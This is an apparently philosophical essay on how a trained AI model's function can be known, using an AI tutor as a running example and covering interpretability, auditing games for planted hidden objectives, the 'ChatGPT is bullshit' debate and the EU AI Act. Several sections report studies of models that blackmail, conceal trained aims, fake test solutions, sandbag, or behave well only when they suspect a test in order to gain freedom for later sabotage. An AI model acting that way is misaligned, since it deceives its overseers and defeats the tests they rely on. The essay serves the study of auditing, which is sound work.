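The examples in the first training task fitted "refuse in stories like these" as well as they fitted "behave ethically under temptation", so the task alone doesn't show which the model learned. The theory of selected functions has the same ambiguity, since a frog's history fits both catching flies and catching small dark things. A tutoring company could train its tutor to refuse thousands of students who beg for the answer, and mistakenly assume that it had learned to withhold answers in general. The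 tutor might pass every test with begging students and still give the solution to one who claims to be checking an answer key.

The last training task also acts on a model that earlier training has already shaped. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether later training had encouraged the blackmail, and concluded that it had mostly failed to cover that kind of situation. Nearly all the safety training had been ordinary chat, so when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic story, it fell back on the portrayals of AIs in its pretraining text, which included a lot of science fiction. If so, new stories about well-behaved AIs should help even if they have nothing to do with blackmail, and they did reduce misbehaviour. In a larger experiment that combined such stories with documents about Claude's principles, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

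Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show the influence of earlier training more directly. They gave two models the same final training, but the models could still end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

Knowing the exact reward may not be enough to predict what a model will learn. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning extended a skill to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, though 1% could be enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied small models that played puzzle games. When the right action was rare at the start, the model learned to use it everywhere in some training runs and never learned it in others.

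Training of this kind compares groups of attempts at the same problem. The researchers could predict which runs would succeed from the number of groups in which the rare action was expected to win. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of succeeding. Predicting this required knowing the model's starting behaviour as well as the reward. An AI tutor that almost never asks students to explain themselves may likewise never learn to, however generously its developers reward it for asking.

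### Stories that are easy to invent

Biologists have long argued about explanations of this type. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues were too quick to invent a story about what each trait had evolved for. They compared such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Any builder who sets a dome on round arches ends up with spandrels, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit theirs so well that the spaces might seem to exist for the mosaics. McCoy and colleagues cite the 1979 paper as a warning about their own method.

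Lotem Elber-Dorozko makes the objection more specific. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, discusses scientists who train a network to do something that people can do, and then treat it as a model of how the brain does it. (Etiology here means causal history.) They often justify this by saying that learning or evolution optimised the brain for the same task. Elber-Dorozko argues that this is plausible only if the ability resulted from an optimising process of its own, and describes several ways in which it may not have:

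- The ability may be a side effect. A lightbulb gives off heat, but a scientist who models it as a heater will miss why it has a thin wire inside a glass bulb.
- The description may be too narrow. A network trained only to tell zebras from tigers can just check for black and white, whereas people also have to tell zebras from chessboards.
- The training data may be unnatural, such as pictures of objects against backgrounds where they don't belong.

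Cipher decoding in GPT-4 is a side effect in this sense, because the model was trained to predict the next word and not specifically to decode ciphers. If we assumed that training had optimised GPT-4 to decode ciphers, we would have no reason to expect "own" in place of "owl". McCoy and colleagues avoid this mistake by starting from next-word prediction. The first training set in the Anthropic experiment was more like the zebras and tigers, because a model could do well on it without learning anything that applied more widely.

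Elber-Dorozko also raises what philosophers call the grain problem, that there is no principled way to decide how finely to describe what a process selected for. We can describe pretraining as teaching the tutor to predict words, to predict the text of mathematics websites, or to predict what follows a student's question. All three descriptions are accurate, but they can lead us to expect different errors.

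Researchers who study trained models have an important advantage over biologists, because developers have a record of the training and can repeat it with one thing changed. It is therefore reasonable to hold these explanations to a higher standard than stories about evolution, and to ask which of them made predictions that could have failed. The predictions about "owl", about sorting numbers, and that stories about good AIs would reduce blackmail all could have. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues took the clearest risk of being wrong, since their count is available before training starts. Kalai and colleagues proved their bound, so no experiment could refute it under its assumptions, but an experiment could refute the prediction about birthdays. The accounts of o1 and of hydrogen bonds are closer to the stories about evolution that Gould and Lewontin criticised. They may be correct, but the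 researchers either had an explanation ready for each outcome or found one afterwards.

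## Whether a model's function can be known without examining its internals

McCoy and colleagues predicted, without looking inside GPT-4, that it would sometimes write a likely word in place of the right one when decoding a message. Some philosophers of science, who call themselves mechanists, would say that this prediction leaves the main thing unexplained, which is what happens in the model between the coded message and the wrong word. They think that explaining what something can do means describing the parts that do it and how those parts are organised.

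### The case for looking inside

In *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argue that analysing a mental ability into simpler abilities, as Cummins proposed, gives only a sketch of a mechanism. The analysis describes what some parts do but leaves out what the parts are, and it becomes a full explanation only when someone fills the gaps. Their opponents thought psychologists could explain a mental ability this way without knowing anything about the brain.

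Suppose we explain the tutor's hints by saying that it checks the student's step, identifies the type of mistake and then chooses a hint for that type. This explanation implies that three separate processes take place inside the model, so it does more than summarise the tutor's behaviour. If the tutor instead goes straight from the look of the student's message to a suitable hint, the explanation is false, even if it fits every hint we have seen.

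Piccinini and Craver seem right about explanations like this one. Their argument is weaker against the claim that the tutor is for helping students learn, or that its role in a lesson is to keep the quicker students busy, because neither claim is about the model's parts. If the second claim is a sketch of a mechanism, that mechanism is the classroom, and we complete the sketch by studying the teacher and the students.

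There are also practical reasons to examine a model's internals. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, points out that scientists often have no independent way to verify what a program computes, so seeing how it reached a result may be their best chance of noticing an error. At the Large Hadron Collider, programs keep only 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. If a program wrongly discards an interesting collision, it also discards most of the evidence of the mistake.

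The main practical reason to examine a trained model's internals is safety. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that we need to know how a system will behave on untried inputs, and that there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the part of the picture that mattered wouldn't explain why a label should outweigh an apple. Researchers then found neurons inside CLIP that respond to both pictures and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other labels. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

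Kästner and Crook want AI researchers to study models as biologists study organisms, by breaking an ability down, finding the parts responsible and intervening on them. They admire a study of the image classifier InceptionV1 by Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced a circuit for detecting curves through five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. The neurons might have been responding only to particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them with artificial curves and found that fill and colour made no difference. They then built a replacement circuit, setting its parameters by hand and guided only by their explanation. It responded to the same images in much the same way as the original, which would be very unlikely if the explanation were wrong.

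Explaining a curve detector is still a long way from explaining what makes an AI tutor offer help. Kästner and Crook accept that this research is slow and expensive, but argue that findings may carry over from one model to the next, and that a requirement that is slow to meet could be useful if it gave politicians time to react. They also concede that researchers can't use a model's internals to predict all its effects in a particular social setting. Even with a complete account of Khanmigo's circuits, Khan Academy might not have known that students in Tennessee would hardly ever write to it.

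### A machine that looks up its answers

The American philosopher Ned Block gave a different argument for caring about internals in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When someone types a message, the programmers' machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. The machine would pass for a person for the whole hour, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, since its programmers did all the thinking. If he is right, intelligence depends on how something produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

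An AI tutor of this kind would give the same hints as one that works problems out. Its designers could have built it to help students learn, it could play the same role in lessons, and someone who treated it as an agent would predict the same messages. On the intentional, causal-role and predictive accounts, both tutors would therefore have the same function. Block's argument shows at most that we can't tell from a tutor's behaviour whether it understands algebra, which is a different question from what the tutor is for.

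Nobody could build the full lookup table. If a student might plausibly type any of 1,000 messages at each turn, a table for conversations of 30 turns needs 1,000<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A tutor that copes well with a wide enough range of unfamiliar conversations must therefore use a more compact method than looking up replies. So behaviour can be evidence about internals, though it won't show exactly what the tutor is doing.

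A model could realistically have memorised a small table of questions and answers. An AI tutor, for example, might have memorised the exercises in a popular textbook along with the usual mistakes, and a teacher who tested it on that textbook would overestimate its ability. The teacher could discover this by changing the numbers and wording of the exercises, without access to the model's parameters.

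### One function, many mechanisms

The usual reply to mechanists is that different mechanisms can do the same job. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of computing 7!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 7. One program multiplies upwards from 1 and keeps a running product. Another treats 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on down. A scientist whose climate model needs factorials can ignore the difference.

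We can learn from the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation whether we run it in computer code or by hand on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin occupy a board, and any coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated although no coin requires a majority of its own kind, which shows how mild preferences could segregate a city. Sullivan concludes that a model's opacity alone doesn't prevent scientists from using it to understand something. They are more often held back by a lack of evidence connecting the model to what they want to understand. Similarly, a school that wants to know why its algebra results improved will usually learn more from its students than from the AI tutor's circuits.

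We can prove that the two factorial programs give the same answer for every number, but two tutors that have given the same hints so far may give different ones tomorrow. We can safely ignore the mechanism when we know that the behaviour will be the same in every case we care about, and we usually don't know this for a trained model.

Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft, offers a way of trusting such a model without opening it. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, on which we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A reliable system is one that gives true or scientifically valid outputs most of the time. Durán means more by this than a good record so far, because the system must also be disposed to give good outputs across an appropriate range of cases. He groups the signs of reliability into three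 types:

- Technical performance, such as low error rates and successful validation against data.
- Scientific practice, including whether the system makes sound use of concepts and expert knowledge.
- Acceptance by a wider community, through debate and attempts to replicate results.

For an AI tutor, these might be its score on new algebra problems, whether its hints agree with what is known about teaching, and whether researchers outside the company can reproduce its results.

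To show why the first type isn't enough, Durán uses a 2016 network that sorted more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its developers, Wu and Zhang, reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine. Durán replies that we still shouldn't believe its classifications, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that a face doesn't reveal. He adds that Wu and Zhang couldn't have justified the classifications by examining the network, since they would have found only the features that produced them.

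Durán seems right that the network's accuracy doesn't justify its verdicts, but looking inside the network might still have been useful. If Wu and Zhang had found that it relied on shirt collars, for example, they would have had a good reason to distrust it. Examining a model's internals may be more useful for finding reasons to distrust it than for showing that it can be trusted.

There is also a difficulty in applying Durán's standard to unfamiliar cases. A tutor's record with ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how it is disposed to treat strange ones, which is where Kästner and Crook expect internals to help. But internals help only if someone understands them well enough to make a prediction. Until then, the more sensible question is which evidence suits which purpose:

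| Question about the tutor | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| What is it for? | Design documents, written instructions, the school's rules |
| Does it help students learn? | A randomised trial |
| Does it hold back answers in ordinary lessons? | Its messages to students |
| Does it work problems out or react to how mistakes look? | Its internals, or its behaviour on unfamiliar problems |
| Which part should an engineer repair? | Its internals |
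| How will it treat a kind of mistake that nobody has tried? | Its internals if anyone understands them, otherwise its record with similar mistakes |

A parent who wants to know whether one refusal was fair needs the kind of reasons that Zerilli thinks are enough for judging a decision.

### The horse and the source tag

Researchers often combine the two kinds of evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues did so in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), which refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious signals from his questioners. They wanted to know what an image classifier that was good at recognising pictures of horses was reacting to.

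Researchers examined an image classifier using attribution, which divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. Their method starts from the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation, dividing the credit at each step until every pixel has some. On many pictures, a large share went to a small tag in the corner naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the training data had this tag.

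When the researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

The attribution required access to the classifier's calculations, but the edits required only its outputs. The edits are also better evidence, because they show that the tag changes the answer and so can distinguish recognising horses from recognising tags, while attribution shows only how one particular method divides credit. But nobody would have made those edits without first suspecting the tag, and ordinary testing wouldn't have raised the suspicion, because the test pictures came from the same collection and had tags too. Someone who looked carefully through the training pictures might have noticed the tag without examining the classifier. A tutor that had learned to recognise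 a publisher's worksheets by their layout could escape notice in the same way.

### Searching for a planted aim

To compare auditing methods fairly, researchers need models whose hidden aims or habits they already know. They therefore hold auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have such an aim or habit and other teams try to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of the four human teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing methods.

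In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model for others to study. It was similar to an earlier model whose aim was to exploit flaws in the reward model, a program that scores a language model's replies during training. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, on invented documents describing about fifty flaws, such as giving higher scores to replies that recommend films or use unnecessary decimal places. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws but left out five, and it learned to exploit those as well, which suggests that it had a general aim and not just a collection of habits. Finally, they trained it to conceal the aim.

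Someone chatting with this model might notice that it ended an explanation of photosynthesis with a list of documentaries, but wouldn't easily see what this had to do with decimal places. Questioning the model didn't help, because after the last stage of training it almost never revealed its aim. Inside the model, however, one feature was active during many of the different habits and also when the model processed the documents about flaws. But the researchers knew the answer before they looked, and the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. They say they don't know whether it would have helped a team that was still searching.

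AI agents have since played the original game many times, which gives a better idea of what each tool contributes. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining internals and for searching the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

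Training data can provide evidence of a model's function without any examination of its internals. An auditor who finds training documents describing the flaws that a model exploits has nearly identified its function. Such documents are evidence about the model's history, which the selection account uses to determine function. A school can normally search neither an AI tutor's training data nor its parameters.

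### Comparisons with and without internal access

One hidden aim is a small sample. For AuditBench, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most versions it had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the overall results:

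| Additional tool | Needs internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues many different pieces of plain text | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message in many different conversations | No | 53.2% |
| The model completes replies from many different openings | No | 51.6% |
| The investigator sees replies after a change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

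The last tool was the worst of those that used internals. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. Other internal tools helped with some models. Models trained on documents about their behaviour, and trained less thoroughly against confessing, were the easiest to audit. With these, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One such model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts when using ordinary chat. A tool that listed the model's active features raised this to 8, but two tools that needed no internals raised it to 15. For the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

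These figures depend on how well the investigator used the tool, as well as on the tool itself. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The list of its active features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, an excellent clue, but the investigator missed it and kept asking general questions. A more capable investigator might learn much more from the same internals. The models' behaviours were also narrow and deliberately planted, and a problem that develops gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find by any method.

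Methods that don't examine a model's internals can still require more access than ordinary users have. The three most successful tools required control over how the model receives and continues text, which a normal chat window doesn't provide. A teacher using a chat window is in the same position as the investigator with a 35.5% success rate, and probably has less time.

Access to internals also added little in a test on medical models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare. They made three copies of each and planted one flaw in every copy, such as reversing the effect of age so that older patients seemed safer. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then audited all 32 models three times each, seeing only their predictions for patients it invented. It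 found the planted flaw in 69 of its 72 audits of flawed copies.

The auditor also had to write a formula that reproduced each model's predictions. For two unaltered neural networks, its formulas accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the predictions when it could only ask for outputs, and 95.1% when it also had the parameters. An earlier study by Liu and Yang, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), compared the same kinds of access on simulated networks. The ability to run calculations mattered there, but access to the parameters did not.

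But the auditor raised many false or exaggerated alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check Liu and Yang had set beforehand. Most of the reports that failed described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The auditor's instructions had also named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a simple script written by people who knew those kinds found all 24 planted flaws.

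These results show how much we can learn from outputs when a model takes only 25 inputs and an auditor can vary them at will. Nobody could map a tutor's behaviour as thoroughly, because students can type anything. GPT-6 Astra also didn't discover what the stroke models were for, because its instructions stated their purpose. It described their mathematical function and used medical knowledge to judge which parts looked wrong.

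Having a model's parameters is also very different from understanding them. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 every parameter of some small image classifiers as plain text, with no way to run them. It did local arithmetic accurately and recovered some real structure, but they found no evidence that it could trace the workings of an arbitrary network. A complete list of parameters doesn't fill the gaps in a mechanism sketch until someone works out what the parameters do together. The comparisons so far therefore count against today's tools for examining internals more than against the mechanists' claim about what a full explanation requires.

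### Models that recognise a test

All evidence from tests depends on the assumption that a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Anthropic's audits illustrate the problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five models correctly without examining any internals. The auditor's own reports and scores would have identified only one of the three saboteurs, because a few incriminating conversations got lost among thousands.

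In one of those conversations, a supposed manager ordered a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that this might be a test, and that refusing would earn it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, which was exemplary behaviour, so only the written reasoning revealed its motive. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained their saboteurs to hide anything, and they identify models that notice tests and behave well during them as a problem for future work.

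We can calculate how much such a model would weaken a discriminating test. In the earlier example, a good result was 90% likely from a tutor that aims at learning and 20% likely from one that aims at approval, so it multiplied the odds in favour of learning by 4.5. Suppose the second tutor now recognises nine tests out of ten, and in those it behaves exactly like the first. The probability that it does the right thing becomes

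0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

and a good result multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.83, or about 1.08. Three good results multiply them by about 1.3, where before they multiplied them by 91. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps if the tutor can recognise them all.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites research in which leading models showed that they could recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. A well-behaved model might carry on as usual after noticing a test, and a model might even behave worse if it takes the situation for a game. But once a model notices a test, we can no longer assume that its behaviour there is typical.

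One response is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and program code to use in its tests. This raised the tests' score on the paper's measure of realism from 4.6% to 32.8%. Models' rate of cheating on their tasks didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, though most of the tests were presumably still easy to tell from real use.

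Examining internals may be most valuable when two models behave alike in every test, because they may still differ inside. Taylor and colleagues found that internal measurements revealed more than questioning did about models trained to hide their abilities, but the measurements also raised false alarms about harmless models. To learn which internal signs to trust, researchers have to study models whose hidden properties they already know, mostly models in which those properties were planted.

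A tutor can also be studied in ordinary lessons, where there is no test for it to recognise. A school could compare how the tutor responds to students who dislike corrections with how it responds to students who welcome them. This would be less controlled than an experiment, because the two groups probably make different mistakes, but it would show how the tutor behaves with the students it is meant to teach.

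## When a model's output counts as a malfunction

Suppose a student working on gravity problems asks a school's AI tutor when Newton published the *Principia*, and the tutor confidently answers 1678. The answer is false, since the right year is 1687, but the tutor hasn't necessarily malfunctioned. A malfunction is a failure to do what a thing is supposed to do, so we first need to know whether the tutor was supposed to get the year right.

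### Where the standard comes from

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held that whatever has an intended function can also fail to perform it. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* (2009), Baker counts a failure as a malfunction if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The artefact fails to perform its intended function, and performing that function is physically possible.
- The failure occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, in the conditions its designers had in mind.

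By this definition, a car that won't start because its tank is empty isn't malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that does nothing useful for a two-year-old. Baker also excludes perpetual motion machines and protective amulets, because nothing could do what people make them for. That reason doesn't apply to the tutor, because a true answer about Newton is possible.

The second condition is harder to apply. The company can't blame the student for being an incompetent operator, since the tutor is for people who don't know the answers. It is also unclear which circumstances of use the designers had in mind. A hair dryer's manufacturer can warn people to keep it away from the bath, but a student can type a question on any subject into a chat window.

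Baker notes that the laws of physics apply equally to machines that work and machines that fail. Likewise, the tutor does the same kind of arithmetic whether it produces 1687 or 1678, and nothing in the arithmetic marks either answer as wrong. Some philosophers would conclude that malfunctions exist only in how we think and talk. Baker disagrees, holding that an artefact's intended function is part of what it is. On this view, when the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, a shuttle went out of existence, which is more than a rearrangement of particles. We can judge the tutor without settling this dispute, because both sides trace the standard to people's intentions or interests.

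De Ridder argued in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (2006) that an explanation of how a machine works doesn't supply the standard either. In a Newcomen engine, an early steam engine that drove water pumps, cold water condenses the steam in a cylinder, which creates a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure moves the piston. This shows that the engine can drive a pump, but not that driving one is its purpose, since the same engine might also be able to tear things apart.

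De Ridder therefore distinguishes a theory of function, which establishes what the engine is for, from a technical explanation, which describes how its parts enable it to do that. Any claim in the explanation about what the engine ought to do depends on the theory of function. When the engine breaks down, the explanation uses that standard to describe how the parts should have worked, and a mechanic can compare this with what they did.

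The company can say that the tutor should have answered 1687, but nobody can say what each part of the network should have done to produce that answer. Engineers who learn that the answer was a malfunction therefore know that something needs fixing, but not where to look.

De Ridder also explains why what designers built a thing to do can matter more than how well it has performed in the past. If a car won't start, its owner can insist that it ought to, because competent engineers built it for transport. If the same car has always lulled a child to sleep and one day doesn't, the parent has much less reason to complain. Similarly, if an AI system built to tutor mathematics has so far been good at dates and then gets one wrong, its users may have little reason to complain.

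The ICE theory needs a small change to cover broken things. Someone who knows that a practical joker has removed a phone's microphone no longer believes that the phone can transmit speech, so condition I fails. De Ridder therefore requires only a belief that the device has *or should have* the capacity. The phone should have it because it would work if nobody had interfered. Nothing comparable happened to the tutor, which may never have been reliable about dates. Our main reason for saying that it should be reliable is what the company has told people to expect.

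### One false date, four verdicts

Each of the four accounts of function supplies its own standard, and the verdict on "1678" changes accordingly:

| Account | What the tutor is supposed to do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | What its makers built it for and told users to expect | Malfunction if this includes answering history questions, otherwise an error outside its function |
| Selected function | What training rewarded | Malfunction if training rewarded true dates, success if it rewarded sounding right |
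| Causal role | What it contributes to the class | Malfunction in a lesson on the history of science if comparable tutors get the year right, irrelevant to teaching algebra |
| Best predicted goal | What its behaviour suggests it aims at | Failure if it aims at truth, possibly a success if it aims to sound informed |

On the intentional account, an AI tutor's wrong answer about Newton is a malfunction if the company advertises help with every school subject. If the company sells help with algebra and warns users that other answers may be wrong, the tutor has made an error outside its function, though the warning counts for less when the company's advertisements show the tutor discussing Newton.

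The selected function depends on the stage of training. If 5% of the relevant passages in the training text say 1678, a model with only pretraining that answers 1678 5% of the time is predicting the text perfectly. Later training can change the function to giving true dates, if a program checks the answers, or to giving confident answers, if raters reward confidence without checking the dates. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also favour confident guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

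The predictive account requires more evidence than one answer. We could ask the tutor for a hundred dates, sometimes telling it that a wrong answer is worse than none. If it admits ignorance of the dates it usually gets wrong when told this, but makes them up in friendly conversation, the aim of sounding informed predicts its behaviour better than the aim of telling the truth.

A school that wants to complain needs the verdict based on the company's stated purpose, because only that purpose determines what the company owes its customers. The other verdicts help to find the cause. If the false date is a malfunction by design purpose but a success by selected function, the company trained the tutor for the wrong thing, and replacing it with another copy won't help.

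### Malfunction, bad design, misuse and side effects

Who has to fix the problem depends on how it came about. The same false date could arise in at least three ways, and the tutor could also have a bad influence while getting every date right:

- Malfunction: the tutor normally looks up dates in a reference work, but the connection fails and it answers from memory. The company's engineers have to restore the connection, and the tutor then works as designed.
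- Bad design: everything works as the company intended, but the company built a tutor that never checks dates. The developers have to give it a reference work or train it to admit ignorance.
- Misuse: a student asks the tutor for a story in which Newton publishes early, then copies the year into a history essay. The school has to deal with the student, although the company may have to label invented passages if it could have expected this.
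- Unwanted side effect: the tutor always gives the right year, so students stop learning to look things up. Teachers can set work that requires it, but they may need a trial to discover that the effect exists.

Baker would put the first two together, since Baker counts defective design as a source of malfunction, along with poor materials and damage. The Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank could explode on impact, is an example of defective design. Grouping the two makes sense if we are asking whether the car failed its driver. It is less useful to a mechanic, who can replace a damaged tank with a sound one but can't fix a bad design by fitting another tank of the same type. Faults in a model's parameters are nearly always like the bad design, because every copy of the model has them.

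### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT is operating normally when it makes false statements. Their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" takes the term from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar tries to hide the truth while a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. They argue mainly from the purpose of a language model, which they take to be producing text that resembles human writing, not conveying truths. They add that the model goes through the same process whether the result is true or false, and on their view the true statements are bullshit too. They reject the word "hallucination" for the false ones because it suggests that the model is misperceiving something.

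Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to the truth, and they are confident that ChatGPT produces it. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, so whether ChatGPT produces it depends on whether ChatGPT can have intentions.

The argument depends on its premise about what the model is for, because the point about the process doesn't rule out that a false answer is a malfunction. A badly calibrated thermometer may go through the same process as a good one, and neither has any concern for truth. The bad one still malfunctions when it shows the wrong temperature, because people made it to show the right one. In the same way, an AI tutor could have no concern for truth and still malfunction when it gives the false answer 1678.

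That premise fits a model with only pretraining, but fits ChatGPT less well. People deploy ChatGPT to answer factual questions, so on Williams's account answering them is one of its deployment functions. Human feedback may also have selected it for telling the truth, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue. If the feedback only followed what raters believed, ChatGPT's selected function would be different, but people would still deploy it to answer factual questions.

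Published responses have mostly questioned how general the conclusion is. Sarah Fisher's "Large language models and their big bullshit potential" (2024) argues that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, but that suitable safeguards can prevent this. A tutor that checked the year before replying might pass Fisher's test. Daniel Tigard (2025) thinks critics have been too quick to conclude that language models are bullshitting.

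In "Machine Bullshit" (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues measured models' indifference to the truth by comparing what the models asserted with their own estimates of what was true. They found that the two were less closely connected after training on human feedback. If feedback can weaken this connection, the models weren't completely indifferent beforehand, so indifference doesn't simply follow from learning to predict words. But the result also supports Hicks and colleagues' distrust of the finished products, which have all had some later training.

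Hicks and colleagues also worry that calling false answers hallucinations makes them sound like occasional faults that engineers will soon repair. The worry is reasonable, but we could give the same warning by calling the problem bad design, without accepting that telling the truth was never the system's function.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases its standard mainly on what the company says. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. A secret plan to make students dependent on the tutor would not appear in those materials, so it would not be part of the tutor's intended purpose.

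"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from behaviour one could reasonably expect from people or other systems. An example is a student claiming to be a teacher to get solutions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the provider has to assess the risks of such misuse, so it can't simply blame the student.

The intended purpose also helps determine which rules apply. Most of the Act's demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for certain uses in education, such as evaluating what students have learned. A tutor that only gives hints might fall outside these rules, but the same model sold for grading students probably wouldn't. A provider has to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

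The Act requires reports of serious incidents, which include any "malfunctioning" of a high-risk system that leads to death or certain other harms, but it doesn't define malfunctioning. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's draft guidance covers cases where a system doesn't perform as intended or misses the performance levels in the provider's technical documentation. These two tests can give different results when the tutor gives the wrong year for the *Principia*. If the company specifies 98% accuracy on factual questions in its documentation, the tutor can make this error and still meet that level, though the company presumably didn't intend the error. A provider could also prevent some failures from counting as malfunctions under the second test by specifying lower performance levels.

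A law that relies on a stated purpose is hard to apply to general-purpose systems. Ferrario suggests that ChatGPT may be for answering questions, automating work and providing comfort on a bad day. When someone uses it as a therapist, its technical function is still to generate text from prompts, but the risks are different. Ferrario wants providers to document these further functions and to list the uses they don't intend.

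The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose a stricter rule: if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose will be "deemed" to include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising contradicts it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the clarity. The rule also makes it harder for providers to benefit from vagueness, but it does so by attributing to them a purpose they may never have had. The guidelines aren't binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

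Users can change a system's legal purpose too. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. This may give Copilot a new, high-risk purpose at that company, which would then take on the duties of a provider, even though the use looks like misuse of Microsoft's product. One lawyer calls the provisions a "massive time bomb", because companies could become providers without realising it. Houkes and Vermaas similarly count users who invent a new use as designers.

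### Changes to the system and to the law

A company that updates its tutor every month also needs to know whether each new version is still the same system. Under the Act, a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment creates a new system if it alters the intended purpose or affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. Ferrario proposes a more precise test, in which a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, its overall level of trustworthiness, and the standards that define that trustworthiness, such as accuracy and fairness.

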